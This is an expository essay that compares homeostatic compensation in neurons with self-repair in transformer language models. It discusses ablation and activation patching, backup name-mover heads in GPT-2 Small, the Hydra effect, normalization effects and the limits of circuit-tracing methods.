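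Only the clamp showed that the two changes have different triggers. A common trigger had seemed likely because both changes push a quiet network towards more activity and the same drugs cause both. Gonzalez-Islas and colleagues suggest that inhibitory synapses are the better candidate for keeping a neuron's firing rate stable. Excitatory scaling may instead preserve the strength of transmission, with any effect on the firing rate as a by-product.

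### When a real cause shows no effect

Methods that infer causes from statistics usually assume causal faithfulness, which means that two variables are statistically independent only if the causal structure makes them so, for instance because neither affects the other and they have no common cause. The assumption fails if a cause acts along two routes whose effects exactly cancel, because the cause then appears unrelated to its effect.

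The lobster neurons come close to this. Let A be the amount of extra I_A, H the extra I_h and D the resulting delay before the neuron fires. If the effects are linear, then

D = aA − bH

where a and b are the strengths of the two currents' effects. The cell adds I_h in proportion to the extra I_A, so H = cA, and therefore

D = (a − bc)A

When c equals a/b, the bracket is zero, so the extra I_A has no net effect on the delay, however large a is. Blocking I_h removes the second term and restores the full effect, aA.

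In most systems, such exact cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence, since nothing makes c equal a/b. This is the usual defence of faithfulness, but a regulated system adjusts itself until the effects cancel. In a house with a good thermostat, the furnace burns more fuel on cold days and the indoor temperature stays the same. Someone who knew only the daily fuel use and indoor temperature would find no relation between them and might conclude that the furnace doesn't heat the house.

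Compensation can hide an effect even when it is incomplete. If it offsets 95% of the effect, 5% remains. The number of cells needed to detect an effect is roughly proportional to the inverse square of its size, so detecting the remainder would take about 400 times as many cells as detecting the full effect, and few experiments on single neurons could include that many.

Some Purkinje neurons fire nearly identical bursts even though they rely on different currents between spikes, mainly sodium in some cells and mainly calcium in others. Blocking three quarters of the sodium current stops every cell from bursting, but comparing the cells without intervening would suggest that the size of that current hardly matters.

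Intervening on a variable can still fail to reveal its effect. Clamping the variable removes other influences on it, but here the effects that cancel each other are downstream of it, so they remain. When MacLean's group added Shal channels, the firing barely changed. To expose the effect, the experimenter has to act before the compensation develops, as with the sudden drug block in flies, or also hold the compensating variable fixed. Compensation through the membrane voltage is too fast for the first approach, so the experimenter has to clamp the voltage.

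Disabling the compensation can have effects of its own. Kulik and colleagues reasoned that if Krüppel organizes the compensation after a neuron loses Shal, removing both should make the neuron fire too fast, as it does when a drug suddenly blocks the Shal current. Instead, the neurons fired more slowly than normal. Removing Krüppel alone had left the firing rate unchanged, so Krüppel matters once Shal is gone, but removing it did not reveal the effect of the missing current.

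## Ablation in transformers and the discovery of self-repair

Language models also compensate for what an experimenter removes. Researchers came across this while deleting components to find out what each one does, much as a physiologist blocks an ion channel.

In an early study in this style, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues gave a language model prompts such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of continuations that differ in gender. They treated parts of the model, including single units (neurons), as mediators, meaning steps on the causal path from the prompt to the output. In Pearl's example of the drug that causes headaches, aspirin is a mediator.

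### What to write in place of an activation

To ablate a component, the experimenter replaces its output with a value that does not depend on the current input. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of texts, and resample ablation uses its output on another text.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is Mary, the indirect object, so they call the task indirect object identification. They replaced a head's output with its mean rather than with zero because later components may rely on the average output as a constant, and because zero ablation gave noisy results.

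The average also depends on which texts are used to compute it. One name occurs twice in every sentence of the task, so an average over these sentences would still contain the information that a name is repeated, which is part of the information needed for the task. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. They also averaged within one sentence template at a time, so that the grammar at each position stayed the same.

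Resample ablation can give a different result from mean ablation even when both use the same texts. Suppose a head's output is 0 on half of all texts and 2 on the other half, and a later component passes on only the amount above 1. Mean ablation sets the head to 1, so the later component passes on nothing. Resample ablation sets the head to 0 or 2, so the later component passes on 0 or 1, which averages 0.5. McGrath and colleagues consider resampling probably the most principled choice because each substitute is a value the component actually takes, but one substitute gives a noisy estimate, so the experimenter has to average over several. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places all three methods on a single scale, as different and usually unmeasured doses of the same intervention.

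### Activation patching

An ablation removes everything a component was contributing, whether or not it is relevant to the experimenter's question. The model's completion of "The Colosseum is in" depends on the landmark, but also on the sentence being in English and being about a location. Activation patching separates these factors by copying activations between two prompts that differ in one respect. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest pairing the prompt with "The Louvre is in" to find the components that handle the landmark, and with an Italian version of the sentence to find those that handle the language.

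*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes activation patching as three runs. The model first processes a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", while the experimenter saves its activations. It then processes a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in". In the third run, it processes the corrupted prompt again, but the experimenter replaces one component's activation with the one saved from the clean run. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that component carried information about the landmark. The experimenter repeats the third run for every component and usually scores each from 0 (no change) to 1 (clean answer fully restored).

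The results depend on how the prompt is corrupted. Some researchers add random noise to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower" instead of naming another landmark. Zhang and Nanda tried both methods on factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, which earlier researchers had taken to be where the model looks up facts. With substitution, the peak was two to five times lower and hardly stood out. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise itself disrupts the model's normal operation.

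Patching a clean activation into the corrupted run, called denoising, tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer. Patching a corrupted activation into the clean run, called noising, tests whether the component is necessary to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these are different questions, since a component can be necessary without being sufficient, or the reverse.

### When either of two parts is enough

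Suppose a component C receives signals from A and B. If either signal is enough for the right answer, noising A or B alone has no effect, but denoising either one restores the answer, which shows that it matters. If C needs both signals, noising either one disrupts the answer and shows that it matters, but denoising either one alone has no effect.

| How C works | Noise A alone | Denoise A alone |
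|---|---|---|
| A AND B | answer breaks | no change |
| A OR B | no change | answer restored |

For example, when Wang and colleagues ablated GPT-2 Small's MLP layers one at a time, the model still identified the indirect object well, except when they ablated the first layer. But when they ablated all the later layers together, it couldn't do the task at all.

Searching for such cases by brute force soon becomes impractical. An experimenter could test all 10,296 pairs of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, but there are far too many larger combinations. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead ran standard search methods with both noising and denoising and compared the connections they found. They classed a connection as part of an OR if denoising found it and noising did not. Removing one such connection from GPT-2 Small changed the output little,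 which is partly true by definition, since noising had already missed these connections. It was more informative to match the connections to the roles Wang's group had assigned to the heads. The connections in an OR came almost exclusively from components with the same role, whereas those in an AND typically came from components with different roles. Most published searches use noising alone, so they recover at most part of each OR, and which part can depend on the order of the search.

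There is more than one way for two parts to each be sufficient, though. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, borrows the distinction between overdetermination and preemption from the philosophy of causation. In overdetermination, several causes act at once and each would have been enough, as when two lamps light the same room. In preemption, one cause, by acting, keeps another from acting, as with an emergency lamp that comes on only when the main one fails.

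Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup components as OR gates, though the comparison holds only for ablation. Denoising finds both components of an ordinary OR gate, but it misses a backup that is inactive in the clean run, because copying over its inactive state changes nothing. To find the backup, the experimenter has to remove the component that normally performs the task and then examine the model again.

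### A transformer as a thing to clamp

Transformers lack much of what makes neurons difficult to clamp. The experimenter can overwrite a single head at a single word, and can compare every component before and after a removal by running the model just twice on the same text. The next run starts from an undamaged model.

The result also doesn't depend on how long the experimenter waits, unlike with neurons. A transformer's weights, the numbers set during training that determine what each component computes, don't change when someone ablates a head. Within a single pass, each component computes its output once, from the outputs of earlier components.

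This leaves only one way for a model to compensate within a pass. Let s be the residual stream that a later component reads and f(s) what it writes. If an ablated head had contributed a to the stream, then in the simplest case the later component now reads s − a, and its output changes by

f(s − a) − f(s)

When this change makes up for part of what the head used to add to the answer, the model has repaired itself. The function f is the same in both terms, so any repair must already be built into the weights as a response to inputs that lack the head's signal. A transformer has no equivalent of the genes that a fly neuron hardly uses until it lacks the Shal protein and switches them on.

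It isn't obvious why training would produce components that compensate for a missing head, since no head is missing in normal use.

### Name movers and their backups

Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. For GPT-2 Small, the difference averaged 3.56, which makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the other. The model gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

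They traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads, which works roughly as follows. Some heads detect that John occurs twice. Others pass this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers a third group away from John. This third group, the name mover heads, attends to the remaining name (draws information from its position) and copies it to the output. The three name mover heads are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, numbered by layer and then by head. Two other heads, the negative name movers, instead lower the logit of the name they attend to.

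When Wang's group ablated all three name movers at once to check whether it had missed any copies, the logit difference fell by only 5%. It should have fallen much further, because the name movers had the largest positive direct effects on the answer.

They then measured the direct effect of every remaining head again. Heads that had slightly raised the score before were now its main contributors. The negative name movers now lowered the score less, and one of them, head 10.7, even raised it. Both changes helped keep the score up.

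Wang and colleagues selected eight of the newly important heads and called them backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of them behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names, and two attended mainly to John. Wang's group acknowledge that the selection was somewhat arbitrary. They took heads outside the other groups whose effect after the ablation exceeded 2%, whatever it had been before. Two of the eight, 9.0 and 9.7, are in the same layer as the earliest name movers. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so ablating the name movers couldn't have changed the input or output of these two.

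Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) returned to this circuit in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. They measured how much ablating each head changed the output of the intact model, repeated the measurement with the three name movers already ablated, and ranked the heads by the increase. A randomly chosen backup from Wang's list ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The standard methods they tested examine only the intact model, and the best of them reached 67%, where guessing would give 50%.

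The response depended on which heads were removed. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage their removal caused. Removing these sets did not reveal the backups, and the ranking was on average slightly worse than guessing.

On their prompts, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together lowered the logit difference 1.9 times as much as the two separate removals combined. The backups' initial contribution of 0.57 was more than a fifth of the original logit difference, so as a group they were already helping, although Gong and colleagues call them dormant.

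The backups also matter for judging whether an explanation of the model is complete. Wang's group built a simpler circuit without the backups or the negative name movers. It performed the task about as well as the full circuit but was much worse at predicting what the whole model would do once further heads were removed. Even the full circuit failed the hardest version of this test, which used a search program to find the combinations of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the model most differently. The gaps between their scores reached 3.09, or 87% of the original score.

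Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero so that the network learns not to depend too much on any one part. This would explain why a model has backups for losses that never occur in use.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a larger model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They used 1,209 factual prompts that the model can complete correctly, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. They ablated a whole attention or MLP layer, rather than a single head, at the last position of the prompt, replacing its output with the same layer's output on each of 15 other prompts in turn.

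They measured each layer's direct and total effects on the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token. To measure the direct effect, they converted the layer's own output into logits.

For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, and the two measures correlated poorly except in the late layers. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, since ablating a layer removes its contribution and may also break later layers that depend on it. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. They admit that the name isn't quite accurate, because the model still performs worse after the ablation.

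To measure the response over all prompts, they added up how much the direct contributions of the later layers changed:

compensation = sum over later layers of (direct effect after ablation − direct effect before)

They then plotted the compensation against the direct effect each ablation had removed. The relation was tightest at layer 23, where a straight line accounted for 92% of the variance. The slope of such a line is the fraction of the loss that later layers restored. Past layer 13 the slope was always below one, so the repair was incomplete even in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the loss.

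The relation did not hold for the earliest and latest layers. Early layers add almost nothing to the logit directly, but ablating them does great damage because later layers depend on their output. Very late layers have few layers after them that could respond to an ablation.

### Backup and erasure

The restored 70% has two sources that the sum doesn't separate, the same two as in McGrath's toy circuits. One is a backup that takes over some of the ablated layer's work. The other, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure, is a layer that always removes part of what an earlier layer adds. When the earlier layer is ablated, the erasing layer removes less, but it doesn't take over any of the work.

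In Chinchilla, McGrath's group found that attention layers such as layer 20 contributed more after an ablation, while many late MLP layers that had been lowering the logit of the leading token lowered it less. The change in the MLP layers resembles how the negative name movers in GPT-2 Small weakened.

Attention produced much of the response to ablating earlier layers, but by layer 22 the MLP response was considerably more predictive. At layer 23, where compensation followed the loss most closely, almost all of it came from MLP layers that erased less. The 92% figure therefore mostly describes weaker suppression, and it is weak evidence that one part of the model takes over from another.

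Google DeepMind trained this model without any dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for self-repair, though it may have strengthened the backups in GPT-2 Small. McGrath and colleagues guess that training itself sometimes breaks a component for a while, so a model that can tolerate such losses learns better. They also mention superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has neurons, as a possible cause, but they tested neither idea.

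McGrath's group acknowledge that whole layers are a coarse unit. If a layer raises the right token's logit after an ablation, we can't tell from the experiment whether it also supplies whatever else the ablated layer computed for later use.

Incomplete repair helps experimenters who rank components by ablation because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, even 30% of a large effect is usually visible. But the remaining effect can be much smaller. Ablating all three name movers reduced the score by only 5%. Small effects are easier to measure in a model than in neurons, because a model repeats the same computation exactly and results vary only with the choice of prompts and substitute values. However, even an accurate measurement of the 5% drop reveals little about what the name movers do in the intact model.

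### Songbirds and attention heads

Hu and colleagues treat self-repair and the songbird experiments as the same inference problem. They argue that in both the bird and the model, the result of an intervention depends on the part removed and on how the rest of the system responds. The intervention can establish that a part is causally relevant, but several accounts of its role may fit the same result.

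The comparison holds only in part, because the two cases mislead in opposite directions. Silencing Nif made it look as if the song might be stored there, because HVC had not yet adapted to the loss. Ablating the name movers made them look nearly irrelevant, because the model compensated immediately. A closer biological match is the Purkinje neuron, which keeps firing bursts with half its sodium current blocked because its potassium currents shrink within the same burst. A bird's recovery after losing Nif shows that its brain can do without Nif after some adjustment, while a model keeps working without its name movers before any such adjustment takes place.

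Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state what operation a part is supposed to perform and then test the predictions that follow. Wang's group had done this for the name movers. If these heads copy names, their weights should turn the vector for a name into a higher logit for the same name. The researchers calculated each head's output if it attended only to a given name, and that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The test removes nothing, so backup heads cannot mask the result by compensating for a missing part.

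## Freezing the rest of the network to measure self-repair

Removing the three name movers lowered GPT-2 Small's score by only 5%. The heads may contribute little, or other components may have replaced most of what they contributed. An experimenter can distinguish these cases by comparing the ablation's total effect with its direct effect, which is measured by freezing everything downstream at its values from the unmodified run.

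The direct effect is easy to calculate because a head's output remains a separate term in the residual stream until the end of the model. *Successor Heads* (2023), a study of heads that continue sequences such as the days of the week, measures it by replacing the head's output only at the end, where the change can't affect any later head or MLP layer.

### A definition of self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turn this comparison into a single number for each token:

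self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

The logit is the correct next token's, and its change is measured in the run where nothing downstream is frozen. In the earlier system with output a + b, deleting a gives −0.3 − (−1) = 0.7.

Rushing and Nanda used resample ablation with unrelated text. The substitute usually has a direct effect near zero, so the direct effect changes by roughly minus its original value. For a head that originally added 0.5 to the correct logit, the possible results look like this:

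| Change in logit | Self-repair | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | no repair |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | partial repair |
| 0 | 0.5 | complete repair |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | overcorrection |
| −0.7 | −0.2 | later components work less well |

The signs reverse for a head that lowers the correct logit. If the head lowers the logit by 0.5 and ablating it raises the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.3.

The measure adds up the changes in later layers, so if ablating a head makes one layer contribute 0.3 more and another 0.3 less, the measured self-repair is zero even though both layers changed. The measure also covers only what the head adds directly to the answer, so it can't show whether later components replace information that the head supplied to them.

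### Single heads on ordinary text

Earlier evidence of self-repair came from narrow sets of prompts, and researchers found the Hydra effect by ablating whole layers. Rushing and Nanda instead ablated one attention head at a time in Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a million tokens of The Pile, the model's training data. They ran similar tests on other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B.

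In Pythia-1B, removing a head often lowered the correct token's logit by less, on average, than the head had been adding. Most heads make a large direct contribution on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda also looked at the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers of each model showed self-repair on these tokens too, so it occurs well beyond sentences about John and Mary.

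The repair was usually incomplete, and it varied greatly from token to token. In Pythia-410M, Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four hand-picked heads. Two of the heads showed repair on average, but the amount ranged from almost nothing on some tokens to more than the head's whole contribution on others, where the model did better without the head. Another head had large direct effects on many tokens, but these barely correlated with the change in the logit after ablation. McGrath's group had seen similarly weak correlations for whole layers. Rushing and Nanda had suspected that those correlations were weak because removing a whole layer was too drastic, but they found the same with single heads.

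A rule such as "late heads are 70% repaired" would therefore be wrong for most heads and most tokens.

### Repair by division

Some of the repair came from the final normalization, which researchers often treat as a technicality. In Pythia models, the attention heads and MLP of each layer run in parallel, so neither receives the other's output. Only the final normalization comes after a head in the last layer, yet Pythia-1B partly compensated for the removal of many of these heads.

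Normalization divides the residual stream by a number S, which is proportional to the stream's length as a vector. Let r be the final stream and w the direction in it that determines the correct token's logit. Then

logit = (r · w) / S

Suppose ablating a last-layer head changes its output by d. The stream becomes r + d, and the divisor becomes S′, so

new logit = (r · w + d · w) / S′

Rushing and Nanda calculate direct effects with the original divisor, so the change in the head's direct effect is (d · w) / S. Substituting this into the second equation gives

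new logit = (S/S′) × (logit + change in direct effect)

and subtracting the original logit gives

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit therefore changes by −0.31, instead of the −0.5 expected from the direct effect alone. The 2% change in the divisor repairs 0.19 of the expected 0.5 drop, or 38%.

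The divisor usually shrinks because components that predict the same token tend to write in similar directions. Removing one of them shortens the stream, and a substitute from unrelated text rarely points the same way, so it doesn't restore the length. Rushing and Nanda checked this on a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, again using the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

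Zero ablation can have a particularly strong effect, and for one last-layer head it shortened the stream by about 5%. In the worked example, this would cancel the loss, because 9.5 / 0.95 = 10. On some tokens, zero-ablating the head raised the correct logit even though the head had been adding to it. But for one head in GPT-2 Small, the three ablation methods changed the divisor about equally. Rushing and Nanda advise experimenters to avoid zero ablation or freeze the divisor.

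Normalization widens the gaps that already exist between logits, but it doesn't restore the information the head supplied. Rushing and Nanda shift the logits so that their average is zero, and dividing by a smaller number then scales them all up by the same factor. At a ratio of 1.02, a 10-logit gap grows by 0.2. The correct and incorrect names in Wang's task were 3.56 logits apart on average, so the same ratio would add only 0.07. Normalization can therefore do almost nothing to replace a head that decides between two tokens that are otherwise about equally likely.

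To estimate how much normalization contributes in general, Rushing and Nanda split the self-repair into three parts:

self-repair = changes in later heads' direct effects + changes in later MLP layers' direct effects + normalization

They measured the first two and attributed the remainder to normalization. In many layers of several models, this remainder was around 30% of the ablated head's direct effect.

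The 30% figure is rough. When a head's direct effect is close to zero, the fraction of it that normalization repairs can be enormous, and the plain averages were too extreme to use. Rushing and Nanda therefore kept only the 2% of tokens with the largest direct effects and limited each token's fraction to between 0 and 100%. With these limits, an average of 30% could mean that normalization repairs about 30% of the loss on every token, or that it repairs all of the loss on 30% of tokens and none on the rest. They also sometimes describe the figure as a share of the self-repair, although they calculated it as a share of the direct effect. If self-repair restored 60% of a head's direct effect and normalization restored 30%, normalization would account for half of the self-repair. A later estimate of normalization's share is lower.

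### Neurons that suppress less

MLP layers can also repair a loss by erasing less of the answer. McGrath's group had found this for whole layers, and Rushing and Nanda, who call it anti-erasure, traced it to individual neurons.

They ablated a head just before the final MLP layer of Pythia-160M and selected the tokens on which that layer repaired the most. For each token, they identified the neuron that contributed most to the repair. This neuron had usually been lowering the correct logit, and it lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole was often raising the correct logit strongly, so measuring only its total effect would have missed the neurons that were lowering it.

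A few neurons can account for much of the repair. When Rushing and Nanda ablated a late head in Llama-7B, the top neuron made up for a tenth of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined, although the layer has 11,008 neurons. This may overstate the top neurons' role, because they chose those neurons separately for each token after seeing the results, and when thousands of neurons change slightly, some will always appear to help. They estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the final layer change by small amounts that mostly cancel out, so the repair from the top few can add up to more than the whole layer's. In Llama-7B, only the top neuron had typically been suppressing the correct token.

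The neurons also differed between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the selected tokens. An experimenter therefore can't prevent this kind of repair by removing a fixed set of neurons.

### The iterative inference hypothesis

Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that training had taught models to repair themselves. They came to doubt this after the normalization result, because that part of the repair is a side effect of arithmetic. They speculate that the iterative inference hypothesis explains some of the rest. Under this hypothesis, the residual stream holds a provisional prediction, and each layer reduces the remaining error.

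Suppose an early component writes a signal to the residual stream that a name needs to be copied. The first head that can copy the name does so and writes a second signal that the task is complete. If an experimenter ablates that head, the first signal remains in the stream without the second, and a later head copies the name instead. This could happen even though no head is ever missing in normal use.

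One test added a head's output back into the stream that the same head reads. One head in GPT-2 Medium contributed less to the correct logit the more of its own output it received, as we would expect if that output included a completion signal. But other heads contributed more when they received their own output, and some showed a mixture of both responses.

The backup name movers sometimes copy names on ordinary text when nothing has been ablated, so they aren't merely spares. They also began copying names in Wang's task when Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read, so the same input can trigger both groups. The experiment doesn't show what normally keeps the backups from copying names in this task, because it removed the contributions of both the name movers and every component between the two groups.

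Some evidence also counts against the hypothesis. Induction heads, which help a model continue a phrase it has seen earlier, don't seem to be repaired, though Rushing and Nanda call this observation anecdotal. Other tasks depend on a chain of specialized heads, such as those that steer the name movers away from John. Rushing and Nanda suggest that some tasks may be too basic to need several heads in turn, and others too complex to perform iteratively. That is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute unless someone can say in advance which tasks the model performs iteratively.

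### Path patching

Many circuit-tracing tools routinely freeze part of the network, so they can miss self-repair. *The Same But Different* (2024), which compares how models trained in different languages work, calls path patching the most standard and widely accepted technique in the field. Path patching measures how one component, the sender, affects another, the receiver, excluding effects that pass through the attention heads in between.

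Wang and colleagues did this in three steps:

1. They ran the model on the original prompt and on a second prompt, and saved the activations.
2. They ran the original prompt again with the sender's output taken from the second prompt and every other head frozen. They recorded the value the receiver would have computed.
3. They ran the original prompt a last time, set the receiver to the recorded value and measured the change in the score.

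Wang et al. measured a head's direct effect on the answer by using the end of the residual stream as the receiver. In step 2 they froze only the heads and let the MLP layers and normalization respond, so their "direct effect" differs from Rushing and Nanda's. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later MLP layer removes 0.7 of it, the direct effect is 1 by Rushing and Nanda's definition and 0.3 by Wang et al.'s.

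*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) turns the method into a formal way of stating which paths carry a behaviour. Freezing suits such claims because they concern a particular path. But it also prevents a backup head between the sender and the receiver from responding to the sender's loss, so the experimenter won't discover that head.

### Graphs with frozen attention

Anthropic's method for tracing circuits freezes different parts of the model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) graph how features affect one another on a single prompt. A feature is a learned unit that ideally represents one concept, such as "sport" or "Michael Jordan". To obtain features, they trained a second network to imitate the model's MLP layers with only a few features active at a time. When they replaced the MLP layers of a small research model with this network, the most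 likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts.

To study a particular prompt more accurately, Ameisen's group added the imitation's errors back as constants. They also froze the normalization divisors and the attention patterns, which determine how much each head draws from each position. The resulting model reproduces the original model's output exactly, and one feature's direct influence on another equals the first feature's activity multiplied by a fixed weight. *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, the page for an open-source tool based on this work, describes the same calculation of direct effects for each active feature.

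Freezing attention hides why information moved. In one example, a text mentions Aunt Sally and later stops after the word "Aunt". The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but doesn't show that a head probably attended to "Sally" because it had followed "Aunt" before. In another, the model answers a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph shows that the model chose B because it had marked B as correct, but not how it recognized 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues report many cases in which this limitation made the graphs essentially useless.

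Freezing attention patterns can also hide self-repair. The backup heads in GPT-2 Small seem to compensate by changing their attention patterns, which freezing would prevent. Attribution graphs also normally show only features that are active on the prompt, so they omit backup features that would activate only if something else failed. Ameisen's group suggest searching for inactive features that a single ablation would activate.

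They tested the graphs by changing features in the real model, mostly with a method called constrained patching. The experimenter calculates once how the changed feature alters the MLP outputs over a range of layers, then clamps those outputs. Only the MLP layers after that range can respond, and the attention patterns stay frozen throughout.

Under these conditions, the direct links in a graph are, in their words, "nearly forced to be confirmed". If the graph shows A driving B and B driving C, suppressing A will almost inevitably reduce B, so the informative test is whether C changes as predicted.

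On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and compared each feature's predicted influence on later features with the measured effect. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good evidence that the graphs identify which influences are large. But we can learn little about partial repair from a rank correlation, because the ranking would stay the same if later components halved every effect.

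In a broader test, Ameisen's group made the same small changes in the original model and in its frozen imitation. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean identical directions. The match worsened over further layers, and the sizes of the effects diverged more than their directions. The group suspects that the frozen normalization may explain the difference in size. Because they also froze attention in the original model, the 0.8 excludes any error from ignoring changes in attention.

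| Method | What it freezes | What can still respond |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect, Rushing and Nanda | everything downstream, including normalization | nothing |
| Path patching, Wang and colleagues | other attention heads, up to the receiver | MLP layers and normalization |
| Graphs, Ameisen and colleagues | attention patterns and normalization | features already active on the prompt |
| Constrained patching | attention patterns, and MLP outputs over a range of layers | MLP layers after that range |

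### When effects nearly cancel

Patching components one at a time soon becomes expensive. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position to test. Attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced as a quick way to find promising components, estimates them all from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, a calculation of how sensitive the output is to each activation:

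estimated effect = (new activation − original activation) × slope

The slope is the rate at which the output changes with the activation, including the effect of any changes downstream. The method therefore estimates the total effect, but it assumes that the slope stays constant over the whole change in the activation.

When other components compensate for a deletion, this assumption can cause a large error in the estimated total effect. Suppose deleting a component has a direct effect of −1 and an indirect effect of +0.9, for a total of −0.1. If the slope overstates the indirect effect by 10%, making it +0.99, the estimated total is −0.01. That is ten times too small, and researchers may overlook the component.

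Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) reduce this problem in *AtP* by freezing one layer at a time. They repeat the calculation for each layer with the slope through that layer set to zero, which is equivalent to holding the layer's output at its original value. They then average the sizes of the estimates. If one layer is responsible for the compensation, freezing it exposes the full direct effect of −1.

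Kramár's group tested this correction on Pythia-12B with a prompt that asks for Barcelona's country. It recovered three important neurons that the simple method had ranked far too low. The direct effects of two were 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, which is good evidence of cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths. Among neurons with some direct effect, the median ratio of direct to total effect was 0.77. The correction helped less when the group averaged over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't on another.

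Attribution patching can also err in the opposite direction. Nanda noticed that it flagged heads in GPT-2 Small as important even when backup heads would fully compensate for them. The backups respond nonlinearly, so the slope at the starting point doesn't predict their response to a full ablation. This error is easier to correct because researchers usually check the highest-ranked components by actually patching them. But patching also measures the total effect, so researchers would drop a head from the list if other heads compensated well for its loss.

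*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes calculating a reliability score for every attention head to identify doubtful estimates, then correcting only those by taking the curvature into account.

Freezing the normalization divisor can help or hurt these estimates. Kramár's group worked out a simple case in which the experimenter replaces the whole residual stream with another vector of the same length. Freezing the divisor is then exactly right, because the true divisor doesn't change. For a small change to the stream, however, freezing the divisor usually makes the estimate worse.

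### Which question the experimenter is asking

Freezing the rest of the network correctly measures how much a component contributed along a specified route in the original run, much as an action potential clamp does for one type of channel. It shows that the name movers supplied much of the original answer.

The same measurement is misleading for testing whether the model needs the component. Freezing the backup heads would suggest that GPT-2 Small can't identify the indirect object without its name movers. To find out whether the model still behaves correctly after losing a component, the experimenter has to let the rest of the network respond.

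Measuring direct effects also misses components that act only through others. As Kramár's group notes, a component that writes at an earlier position has no direct effect on the next token, because the model computes its prediction from the last position. The heads that detect the repeated "John" would therefore appear to contribute nothing, although the name movers depend on their output.

Rushing and Nanda ask what the "true effect" of a head would be if it had a large direct effect but later components completely repaired its loss. There may be no single answer, because the head contributed to the original output but the model can do without it. For researchers who only need to rank components, as in a circuit search, partial repair matters mostly for borderline components, which they may wrongly include or leave out.

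Experimenters can also locate the repair by letting one part of the network respond while freezing the rest. When Rushing and Nanda froze everything after the ablated head except the normalization divisor, a noticeable part of the lost logit came back, even though no later head or MLP layer had changed its output.

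## Clamped states that a model never reaches by itself

Removing the name movers while freezing their backups puts GPT-2 Small in a state that ordinary sentences don't produce, because the backups normally respond when the name movers' output is missing. A plain ablation can also create such a state, because the substitute output may not match what the other components have computed from the text. Researchers call these states off-distribution. The network wasn't trained on them, so its reaction may reveal little about how it handles ordinary text.

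Poor space clamp creates a similar mismatch in a neuron, because the cell body is at the chosen voltage and the dendrites aren't. In both cases, the clamped variable has the intended value, but the rest of the system doesn't match it. In a transformer, however, the mismatch doesn't come from weak control, so a stronger clamp can't remove it.

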